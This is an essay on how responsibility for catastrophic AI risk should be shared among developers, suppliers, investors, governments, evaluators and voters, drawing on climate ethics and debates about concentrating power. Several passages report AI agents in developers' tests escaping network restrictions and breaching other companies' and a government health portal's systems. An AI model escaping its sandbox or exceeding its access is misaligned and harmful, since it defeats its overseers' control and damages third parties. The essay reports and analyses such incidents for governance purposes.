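The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If even one did, Anthropic would be a frontier developer under California's law. But the law's main duties concern models above the threshold, so they might not apply to a model that advanced the frontier with less compute. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of these models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model powerful enough.

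Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and in three years it would fall below the European threshold as well. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but the lower thresholds would cover even more harmless models.

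This also affects how many organisations could build such a model. An Nvidia H100, an older chip, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 3,000 chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time. Far more companies and governments can get 3,000 chips than 30,000. backslashN worries that this undermines plans for international agreements that depend on monitoring every large computing cluster, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build a dangerous model.

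Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the European nor the American rules came with an independent technical way to check them. A developer might also stay under the threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each developer commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could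 therefore have quite different abilities.

Testing for dangerous abilities would be more direct than measuring compute, but a developer can do this only once it has a model, and by then someone may already have stolen the model or it may have escaped control. Compute is still useful for deciding which developers to examine first, but it is a poor guide to how much work on AI risk each of them owes.

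### Regulating the company instead of the model

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using the model as the unit of regulation. Its main example is reasoning models, which get much of their ability from extensive reinforcement learning. Rules written before these models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. The essay adds that models may soon stop being fixed, if developers find ways to let them keep learning after release.

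Another reason to look at the company is that some of the danger arises before any release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A law that applied only when a developer released a model would have come too late. It would also miss a developer that kept its strongest model to itself and used it to build the next one.

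Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. All three are facts about a company that no one could learn by examining a single model.

Total compute would also be a better measure of a developer's power than the compute used to train any one model. Besides training models, developers use their chips to run experiments and the AI agents that do much of the research. A law could therefore apply to companies based on their total compute, which would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained each model.

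A purely company-based rule could miss a small laboratory that trained a specialised biological model more dangerous than any chatbot. The best test would probably cover any company with enough total compute, and any developer, whatever its size, whose model showed a dangerous ability.

### Developers and the people who work for them

Laws of this kind apply mostly to developers, but other groups can do things that developers can't. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes dividing the work according to each group's actual control over models and their uses, its access to information, and its ability to respond. The World Internet Conference is an organisation based in Beijing, and contributors to the report came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei as well as from European universities. The proposal is a version of the capacity principle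 that usefully counts knowledge as a kind of power.

By that standard, developers have the most responsibility. Only they can decide not to start a training run, and they see a model's failures first. The World Internet Conference wants them to keep records of testing and updates, limit what their systems can do, and give outside evaluators what they need.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest that each developer should publish who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who answers for the decision to go ahead. It should also publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building takes three months and checking takes five, the developer may start on the next system before anyone understands the last one. Neither number shows that a system is safe, and a company could manipulate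 both, but a growing gap would be a warning.

A developer could do all this alone without telling its competitors how its models work. But doing so would not slow anyone down, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A developer in that position can still make its own systems safer and support rules that would slow its rivals too. It should certainly not lobby against such rules.

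Employees often know things that the chief executive doesn't. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but the company understood its significance only after an audit in July. An engineer who sees something like that has a duty to report it, and the company has a duty to make reporting safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare safe reporting to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the whole factory without being punished. They also propose that only an independent supervisor be given the names of employees who object.

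Employees can also resign, or stay and speak out. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests whether models are safe, stayed and said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither choice is obviously right for everyone. Coxon's resignation drew more attention to the danger, but Hubinger can still find problems in models that no outsider will see.

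### Companies that supply chips, computing power and money

Infrastructure providers scored low in the Delphi study, which seems too lenient. A handful of companies design and make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and a few more rent them out in large numbers. They rarely cause harm directly, but they have a lot of leverage. The study grouped companies that supply data with those that supply computing power, which may have hidden this leverage, a limitation that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

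A chip maker can refuse a sale, but it loses most of its influence once the chips leave the factory. A cloud company keeps its influence for as long as the customer rents the chips, because it can notice a very large training run and suspend it. Cloud companies therefore have a stronger duty than chip makers to watch for danger, while chip makers have a stronger duty to know their buyers.

A government can stop customers from moving to a rival supplier by imposing the same rule on every supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be able to buy or rent enough advanced chips to train risky models. This would be an efficient kind of second-order responsibility, since the government would need to supervise only a few suppliers to influence every developer. Given Anthropic's figures, this approach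 looks less reliable than it did in 2025, because controls on 3,000 chips are much harder to enforce than controls on 30,000.

Investors can refuse to fund a developer, and large shareholders can vote against its directors. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that pension funds and other big investors have a selfish reason to use this power. These investors own shares in nearly every large company, and most of those companies are starting to rely on AI. They can sell their shares in one risky firm, but that won't protect the rest of their holdings if AI does widespread damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to ask every developer to say who can stop a dangerous project, and to publish the names of developers that don't answer.

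So far, most of the money has encouraged speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in eleven months. Once a company has made commitments on that scale, its investors stand to lose a lot if it pauses. Investors have the most influence before they pay, so a fund deciding whether to buy shares when a developer first lists on a stock exchange should ask its questions before it buys.

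Hospitals, banks and other customers have some of the same leverage, because developers need their business. They also have a direct duty that nobody further up the supply chain can carry out for them. Unlike the developer, a hospital knows which of its decisions depend on the model, so it has to appoint someone who can overrule the model and make sure that person has time to do it.

### The American and Chinese governments

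The United States and China together have legal authority over nearly all frontier developers. Each government can require developers in its own country to test their models, admit inspectors or stop development. Neither can do this to the other's companies, and each worries about falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but he also wrote that democracies could do so only to the extent that they could keep a lead over China.

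Only the two governments together can remove that obstacle. They could agree on a limit for both countries and a way to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites, though they had little trust in each other. Training runs are harder to inspect than missiles, especially if they need fewer chips than people thought. As with nuclear disarmament, each government owes a serious attempt to reach such an agreement. Neither has to wait for the other before making its own developers more careful.

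Both governments also use AI. Military and intelligence systems are among the most likely to cause irreversible harm and the least likely to leave a public record, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want governments to record who decides to deploy each one, even if the details stay secret. Legislatures could require this record before approving funding. The World Internet Conference report leaves out military AI, so its otherwise sensible division of labour makes nobody responsible for controlling some of the most dangerous systems.

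Governments are also the only group that can make the others' duties compulsory. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer can withdraw from a contract with an outside supervisor or move the work abroad. It can't withdraw from a law, although it can lobby to weaken one. Ideally, governments and developers would make up for each other's failures, but Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken both at once, if developers cut corners to keep up and press governments to let them.

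### Other states and the United Nations

Some countries without a leading developer have leverage that the two great powers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore help enforce a limit on computing power, or make it fail by refusing to help. The European Union's leverage is its market, which few developers want to give up.

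Most other states can at least prepare for accidents. The World Internet Conference used public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions, but only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and a similar share had clearly assigned responsibilities. Public documents can make a country look better or worse prepared than it is, and the sample included only three lower-income countries. But a government can set up an office that takes reports of AI failures and warns other countries about them, even if it has no frontier developer.

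The United Nations can provide an account of the facts that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote, though it can't stop a training run. Its scientific panel on AI provided such an account in September 2026 with its brief on the OpenAI incident. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. If OpenAI's rivals had said the same, people would have suspected their motives.

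### Evaluators, users and voters

Independent evaluators can offer a judgement that the developer didn't write, but only if the developer lets them see enough. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal information and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the removal and describe most of the missing evidence in general terms.

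The company may have had a good reason, since publishing the details could have made the race worse. But readers had to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. A regulator with the legal right to see everything could check the evidence in private. As long as evaluators rely on a developer's permission, they can't be responsible for dangers it doesn't show them, and the developer and the government remain responsible for finding those dangers. Evaluators still owe the public a clear statement of what they couldn't see and who paid them, which journalists and campaigners can use to ask for more.

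Ordinary users have a strict duty not to misuse AI, but only a modest one to make it safer. They can report strange or dangerous behaviour, and they sometimes see failures that testing has not found. The World Internet Conference asks them to do little more than report, and wants reporting to be easy and private. Users can also switch to a more careful company, though a company will hardly notice losing one subscription. A hospital group or a university that changes supplier has much more effect, so the people who choose software for large organisations have a greater duty than ordinary users.

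Voters, unlike customers, can replace the people who write the rules. They don't need to understand reinforcement learning to ask a candidate whether regulators should be able to stop a dangerous training run. But this power is unevenly distributed. An American voter has a small say in the government with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A voter in Kenya has none, and Chinese citizens can't vote their national leaders out. A worldwide AI catastrophe could kill all of them. The American therefore owes more effort than the Kenyan, who can still press her own government to raise the issue at the United Nations.

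## Responding when the powerful do less than their share

A fair division of responsibility helps only if people keep to it, and the most powerful agents often don't. When everyone does their fair share, the people at risk get the protection they are entitled to and nobody bears too much of the burden. Caney points out that whenever someone defaults, such as a large emitter that does nothing, either the people at risk lose some of that protection or somebody else has to do more.

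### Caney's six responses

Caney lists six ways to respond to noncompliance.

| Response | Example from climate policy |
|---|---|
| Modify the target | Governments settle for 2°C of warming instead of 1.5°C |
| Reallocate responsibility | Willing countries cut their emissions further to make up for unwilling ones |
| Shift burdens onto third parties | A government promotes biofuels, although they may raise food prices |
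| Shift burdens onto defaulters | Victims of climate change act against the defaulters in ways that would normally be wrong |
| Compromise other moral ideals | A government floods a valley of great natural value to build a hydroelectric dam |
| Change the incentives | Campaigners persuade a government to stop subsidising fossil fuels |

Lowering the target is usually the worst response to a catastrophic risk. A government that settles for 2°C of warming can tighten its target later, though some of the harm will be permanent, but one that accepts a 2% chance of nuclear war in a decade instead of 1% may not survive to do the same. Even so, setting a target that can't be reached doesn't protect anyone, and halving a risk is far better than giving up.

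Shifting burdens onto third parties is easier to defend when the burdens are small and temporary. If a government won't inspect laboratories, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen every order more strictly. This would delay some innocent researchers by a few days, which is worth it to make an engineered epidemic less likely.

Giving up other ideals needs more care, because an emergency can seem to justify nearly anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives geoengineering as an example of an extreme measure that people might accept only in an emergency. Blocking some of the sun's rays might cool the planet, but it could also affect the Indian monsoon and cause another disaster.

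It seems fairer to put the burden on the defaulters. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) asks whether the danger of a climate catastrophe could justify protests that go beyond civil disobedience. The writer Andreas Malm, for example, defends letting down the tyres of SUVs. McLaughlin takes no side, but describes the worries that talk of an emergency might be used to excuse objectionable tactics and that a militant minority might put people off joining a mass movement. Sabotage against nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous, because damage to a warning system could look like the start of an attack. Sanctions also burden defaulters, and governments can lift sanctions that turn out to be a mistake.

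Changing the incentives has the best chance of preventing the powerful from failing to do their share again. Caney notes that governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, four times what they spent on renewable energy. Environmentalists could campaign against these subsidies with libertarians, who dislike subsidies of any kind. But new incentives can take years to work, and when a false missile warning appears, someone has to step in at once, regardless of who should have prevented it.

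The right response also depends on who is responding. Caney thinks it implausible to tell a Bangladeshi villager to cut her emissions because others haven't cut theirs, but a wealthy American might well have to cut his further.

### Taking up the slack

Philosophers call doing the share of someone who fails to do it "taking up the slack", and they disagree about whether anyone has to. Peter Singer imagined ten children drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore, any one of whom could rescue them all. If nine adults walk away, the question is whether the tenth has to save only one child or all ten.

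Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, holds that nobody owes more because others do less than their share. He thinks the duty to help people belongs to everyone together, and each person owes only what would be a fair share if everyone complied. Otherwise a generous person would owe more to the world's poor each time a selfish one refused to give. At the pond, this rule seems to require the tenth adult to rescue just one child. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reads Murphy as accepting that if two passers-by find two drowning children and one passer-by leaves, the other has to rescue only one child. But Kugelberg and Stemplowska write in *Partial Compliance Theory* that Murphy allows that his rule may not apply to some special emergencies.

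Murphy's rule is based on the idea that people shouldn't have to suffer for others' moral failures. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people who need help shouldn't have to suffer for those failures either, and that they would suffer much more.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska also doubt that anyone can set the shares in advance. The adults might reach the pond at different times, and there is no obvious moment to count them. If one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine have nobody left to save, so what a person owes depends on what others do. The tenth adult's duty also seems to be the same whether the other nine walked away or a fallen tree blocked their path.

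David Miller answers that the nine adults, unlike the tree, are responsible for what they did. That is a good reason to blame them and perhaps to charge them later, but the children still need rescuing. Miller's *Taking up the slack* (2013) examines what justice requires in such cases. According to *Bridging The Emissions Gap* (Schwenkenbecher, 2013), Miller concludes that people have humanitarian reasons to cut emissions by more than their share, but that nobody may force them to.

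Horton's position is the most convincing. He agrees with Murphy that it is unfair to ask people to do more than their share, but he weighs this unfairness against other considerations. If saving a second child requires only a small sacrifice from a passer-by, her complaint is weak and the child's life easily outweighs it. If the extra sacrifice would ruin her, the complaint might be decisive.

Schwenkenbecher applies similar reasoning to the gap between the emissions cuts countries had promised to make by 2020 and the cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C. The United Nations put this gap at 8 to 13 billion tonnes a year. She argues that capable states should help close it even if others won't, because the harm would be unjust and irreversible. When a state fails to do its share and the effects can be reversed, the others have time to persuade it. Otherwise they can only step in or let the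 harm happen.

Schwenkenbecher reports that Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters*, reject the objection that doing extra puts a state at a disadvantage. Their reason is that doing its own share while others do nothing also puts a state at a disadvantage, so the objection would excuse everyone from doing anything. They accept, though, that taking up the slack is unfair in another way.

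Murphy's rule covers only duties to help. It doesn't excuse an agent that creates the danger, so the United States has to prevent accidental launches of its own missiles whatever Russia does. The rule matters more to Ireland, which would be helping if it paid for safety measures that Russia could afford but refused to buy. On Horton's view, Ireland should pay if the measures are cheap and would work. It could then ask Russia to reimburse it, although Russia might learn that refusing gets other countries to pay.

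### When the weak cannot replace the strong

Others can take up the slack only if they can do the defaulter's work. In the earlier example of an engineered epidemic, A is a government that could inspect laboratories, B a company that could screen DNA orders, and C an institute that could list dangerous sequences. Together they would remove 9 percentage points of a 15% risk. If A defaults, B and C can remove only 2 points, less than their own combined share of 3.5, and the risk falls only to 13%.

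B and C have no power to enter other people's laboratories, but if they could get A to act, the inspections would remove another 7 points. If pressing A raises the chance of inspections by 30 percentage points, it removes 2.1 points on average, slightly more than everything B and C can do without A. They can usually press A and still do their own work.

Schwenkenbecher describes three people who find someone trapped under a wardrobe that takes four people to lift. They have no duty to try to lift it when they can't succeed, but they still have to do something, which presumably includes shouting for a fourth person. Similarly, a weak agent's most important duty is often the second-order duty to press a strong agent to do its share.

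The weak can also choose when to apply pressure. Caney recommends pressing governments when they review a treaty. The parties to the Paris Agreement reviewed their progress in 2023 and are due to do so every five years. Before each review, campaigners can publish tables that rank governments by their promises and results. B and C could do something similar before A sets its budget. C knows which sequences are dangerous and B knows how often people try to order them, so together they can show voters what A is ignoring.

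### "If we stop, others will go on"

Powerful agents often respond to pressure by saying that stopping would be pointless because their rivals would carry on. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

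Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) added, when it announced the change, that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that one company could achieve some of the safeguards, citing as an example a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise such security, but a much weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company that can't protect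 a model can still decide not to build it. The case for dropping that promise therefore depends on whether one company pausing by itself would do any good.

A developer's excuse that stopping wouldn't reduce the risk is sometimes true. If, to use invented numbers, a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless ones have 4% each, the total risk is about 9%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 8%. But if its staff, chips and customers move to the other two and raise their chances to 5% each, the total rises to about 10%, so stopping does harm. However, every developer can claim to be the careful one, and they can't all be right.

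Those who cite rivalry as their excuse for carrying on are less to blame if the excuse is true. But the excuse reduces blame less for a company that helped start the race, because that company is partly responsible for the rivalry.

A company may be right that it can't prevent the harm by stopping alone, but that doesn't excuse a failure to seek an agreement. A company that would stop if its rivals did has a strong reason to try to make them stop. Like the fishermen in Friedenberg and Halpern's example, who may be unable to save their lake by individual restraint, it can still press the others. It also loses little by offering to stop if they do, even if they refuse.

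Governments have offered to cut their emissions further if other countries act too. Schwenkenbecher describes Australia's promise to cut its emissions by 5% from 2000 levels by 2020 whatever others did, by up to 15% under a modest global agreement, and by 25% under an ambitious one. Other countries can see from an offer like this what they would gain by acting, but if they all wait for one another, none of them will act. Henry Shue, whom she quotes, complained that rich countries were refusing to do even their own share until others had done theirs.

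Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading rivals can show this for their models and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when a pause might matter most. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

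The new policy recognises a duty to seek agreement. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers create similar risks, it must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. An offer that named the rivals, the limit and the method of checking compliance would be more useful still, because OpenAI or Google could accept it.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include both safety researchers and people who want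 AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the February decision as a broken commitment. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy. But if a company can rewrite a promise shortly before it becomes burdensome to keep, nobody should rely much on the promise, which is a strong argument for putting such rules into law.

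The charge of racing to be first is harder to answer. The fact that others will go on might justify keeping up with them, but it doesn't justify getting ahead, because that gives them a reason to hurry. Anthropic could reply that the leader has the most influence over safety standards. That may be true, but any company that wants to lead could make the same argument.

None of this makes Anthropic's calls for regulation worthless. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss states that refuse to admit refugees but force other states to admit them. The other states may resent the hypocrisy, but they still have duties to the refugees. Similarly, OpenAI can't reject a sensible safety rule just because Anthropic proposed it.

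### Many hands

It is often unclear who made a company's decisions, which makes its excuses even harder to judge. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because both ignore what each person did, knew and could have prevented. He also thought officials can't plead ignorance if they should have expected the kind of mistake that occurred.

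In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends partly on when it discovered the breach.

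A delay like this can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose an engineer reports a breach to her manager, the manager waits for the security team to confirm it, and the lawyers want a complete list of the files involved. Each assumes somebody else will call the government. None of them has done anything terrible, but the government doesn't hear about the breach for three months.

The best remedy is to choose in advance one person who must notify the government within a fixed time. If nobody has that job, the executive who should have created it is responsible for the gap, even if she never heard about the breach. In later work, Thompson similarly put more weight on the duty to design organisations that prevent such failures.

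### Is Acton's rule fair?

In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who had written a history of the papacy. Acton thought the book too lenient towards popes who had allowed persecution. He refused to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour, and wrote that any presumption should be "against the holders of power, increasing as the power increases". His famous remark that power tends to corrupt comes from the same passage.

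Acton's suspicion of the powerful would be an unfair rule for finding people guilty, because even if power corrupts most people, a court can't convict one minister for what other ministers have done. But Acton also gave a narrower reason for it, that "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility". Nobody could put a Renaissance pope on trial, so historians had to judge him more strictly. By this reasoning, suspicion should increase with unchecked power, and a prime minister whom courts and parliament can question deserves less suspicion than a minor official whom nobody can question.

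Acton's rule is much fairer as a guide to who should have to explain themselves. Suppose a small software company and a frontier developer are equally honest, and each has a 5% chance of hiding a serious fault. The fault would do $1 million of damage at the small company and $1 billion at the developer. An inspection costs $100,000 and always finds the fault in time. It would prevent an expected $50,000 of damage at the small company, less than its cost, but $50 million at the developer. The developer should therefore have to accept the inspection, even though it is no more likely than the small company to be hiding something.

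The developer has most of the evidence about its own systems, so it can usually answer a question with far less effort than outsiders would need to investigate it. If it refuses to answer, outsiders can reasonably become more suspicious, but they should still have evidence before accusing it of a particular wrong.

### Ways to hold the powerful to account

Disclosure is the least intrusive way to get such answers. Anthropic has promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. This should help outsiders notice gradual changes, but it would be far too slow for a breach like the one in Australia. A company that writes its own reports can also leave things out. Anthropic requires an outside review if a report covers a model that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI and leaves out important information. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which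 appoints some of its directors, has also been able to request a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust has the power to approve them.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to be careful, and works best for harms that are common and fairly small. It would have done little about the Australian delay, because the direct effects were minor and any compensation would probably have been small. It is also poorly suited to a global catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

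Whistleblowing can be the fastest method, because an employee who knew about a breach could tell the government the same day. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and doesn't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. But these reports go to people inside the company, who may have reasons to keep a problem quiet. Employees also need a protected way to reach a regulator that can act on what they report.

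Regulators can demand documents and intervene before anyone is hurt. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover and restrict a model's access to the European market. However, The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could not use these powers against the conduct that worried it.

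Courts are useful when regulators can't or won't act, because private groups can start a case themselves. In November 2026 the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

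Using executives' public warnings as evidence against them seems fair, since someone who describes a danger can't claim they didn't know about it. But it could discourage executives from speaking up, so courts and regulators should treat hiding a danger as worse than admitting one.

The suit would partly answer the excuse that no company can stop while its rivals continue, because an order against all five companies would stop them at the same time. The order would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and a judge in San Francisco can't negotiate with the Chinese government.

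## Keeping responsibility from justifying more power

The idea that the powerful owe more can become a reason to make them more powerful. This happens if a government or company with a heavy duty to prevent a catastrophe says that it can't carry out this duty without more power, and others accept the claim. People may also be tempted to conclude that if no court can stop the American and Chinese developers together, the world needs an authority that can.

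### From duty to authority

The argument has four steps.

1. Those who can do more to reduce a catastrophic risk have a greater duty to reduce it.
2. Anyone who has a duty is entitled to the means of carrying it out.
3. More power over other people would help the powerful to carry out their duty.
4. So the powerful are entitled to more power over other people.

An agent that gains power this way has a greater duty under the first step, and can then use the argument again to ask for more power.

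The mistake is in the second step. The first is the capacity principle, and the third is often true. A duty to reduce a risk is a reason to use whatever permissible means one has, and it may give other people a reason to help, but it doesn't include a right to decide for them. The nurse on the plane can ask the pilot to land early for the sake of her patient, and he should listen to her, but she can't take over the cockpit if he refuses.

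Some duties do come with authority. A fire officer can order people out of a burning building, but only because the law lets her, and the same law limits what she can order. A retired fire officer walking past may know just as much about fires, but he can only warn people to leave.

A duty can require an agent to seek power in ways that others are free to refuse. For example, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell a company without leverage to look for ways to gain some. A retailer that does this by joining other buyers needs their agreement, and they can leave later.

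Sometimes an agent can do its duty best by having less power. An American president could probably do more to prevent a mistaken nuclear launch by giving up the sole authority to order one than by acquiring any new power. The four-step argument leaves out this possibility because it covers only what the powerful could do with more power.

### The case for concentration

One advantage of concentrated power is that fewer parties have to agree. Suppose every frontier developer has promised not to train a certain kind of dangerous model, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all of them keep it is about 86% with three developers and about 21% with thirty.

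Concentrating power also reduces the problem of many hands, because a single laboratory inspectorate has nobody else to blame. But knowing whom to blame is useful only if somebody can punish or replace them, which is hard when they control everyone else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument for very strong central power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed blessings, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to get, but if anyone could have made them at home, the world might have lost many of its cities.

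Ordinary policing could not cope with such a weapon. Suppose one adult in ten million would try to destroy a city in any given year. Among five billion adults, that makes 500 attempts a year. If police stopped 99% of them, five would still succeed every year. To reduce the losses to one city a decade, police would have to stop 99.98%.

Bostrom therefore considers a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials and AI systems would monitor the tags and could send drones or police. Some black-ball technologies would also require stronger global governance, because the danger would come from states. Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone has found such a technology, so his argument is conditional, and he recognises that the same powers could help a tyrant. But he adds that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before the invention. People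 would then have to accept it before anyone could show that they needed it.

### Cremer and Kemp's reply

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that recommendations like this could themselves cause a catastrophe. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers, and the greater the fear, the more power they can justify. The United States passed the Patriot Act only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still support much of the country's surveillance. Cremer and Kemp call this habit of reasserting authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex", and the threat of human extinction would give governments the strongest excuse for it.

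Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. The danger of sudden nuclear war helped justify letting one person order a launch, an arrangement that Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". The same danger helped justify far more military secrecy, which weakened democratic control and probably did little to stop the weapons from spreading. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the United States became less democratic without necessarily becoming safer.

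They also doubt that Bostrom's system would work, because there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. And the organisations that would run the system are often the same "agents of doom" that Kemp blames for the risks.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate and vote on which risks to take. They argue that the future of humanity concerns everyone, that diverse groups tend to solve hard problems better than small elites, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that might kill them. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war.

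Some of Cremer and Kemp's evidence is weaker than the rest. They cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters when governments had more emergency powers, even after controlling for the severity of the disasters. But governments might adopt such powers because they already expect to handle disasters badly. Democracy also didn't prevent the thermonuclear monarchy, since the United States held elections throughout. Cremer and Kemp could reply that nobody ever asked the voters about launch authority. A citizens' assembly couldn't meet in the few minutes after a missile warning, but it could decide in advance who should respond and how.

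They would rather ban some technologies than watch everybody. They cite weather modification as a precedent. The United States used it as a weapon in Vietnam, and a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed it. A ban also needs enforcement, but inspecting the few companies that sell synthetic DNA or advanced chips requires much less power than putting a camera on every person. Bostrom's proposal is therefore hard to justify unless a technology is devastating, cheap, and doesn't depend on any ingredient or step that a few suppliers control. If someone invented such a technology, a ban alone would not be enough.

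### Power that is used well

Cremer and Kemp mostly worry that governments will abuse their powers. Philosophers in the republican tradition object to unchecked power even when nobody abuses it. Philip Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but the law of the time would let him stop her whenever he chose. Pettit thinks Nora isn't free, because everything she does depends on her husband's goodwill.

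A world government that watched everyone and arrested only terrorists would put all of humanity in Nora's position. Bostrom could answer that people are also at the mercy of anyone who can build a bomb at home. They are, and republicans don't want a state too weak to protect people from criminals. But they want the people it protects to be able to question its decisions and replace those who make them. So republicans can accept inspectors with strong powers if courts and legislatures can overrule them.

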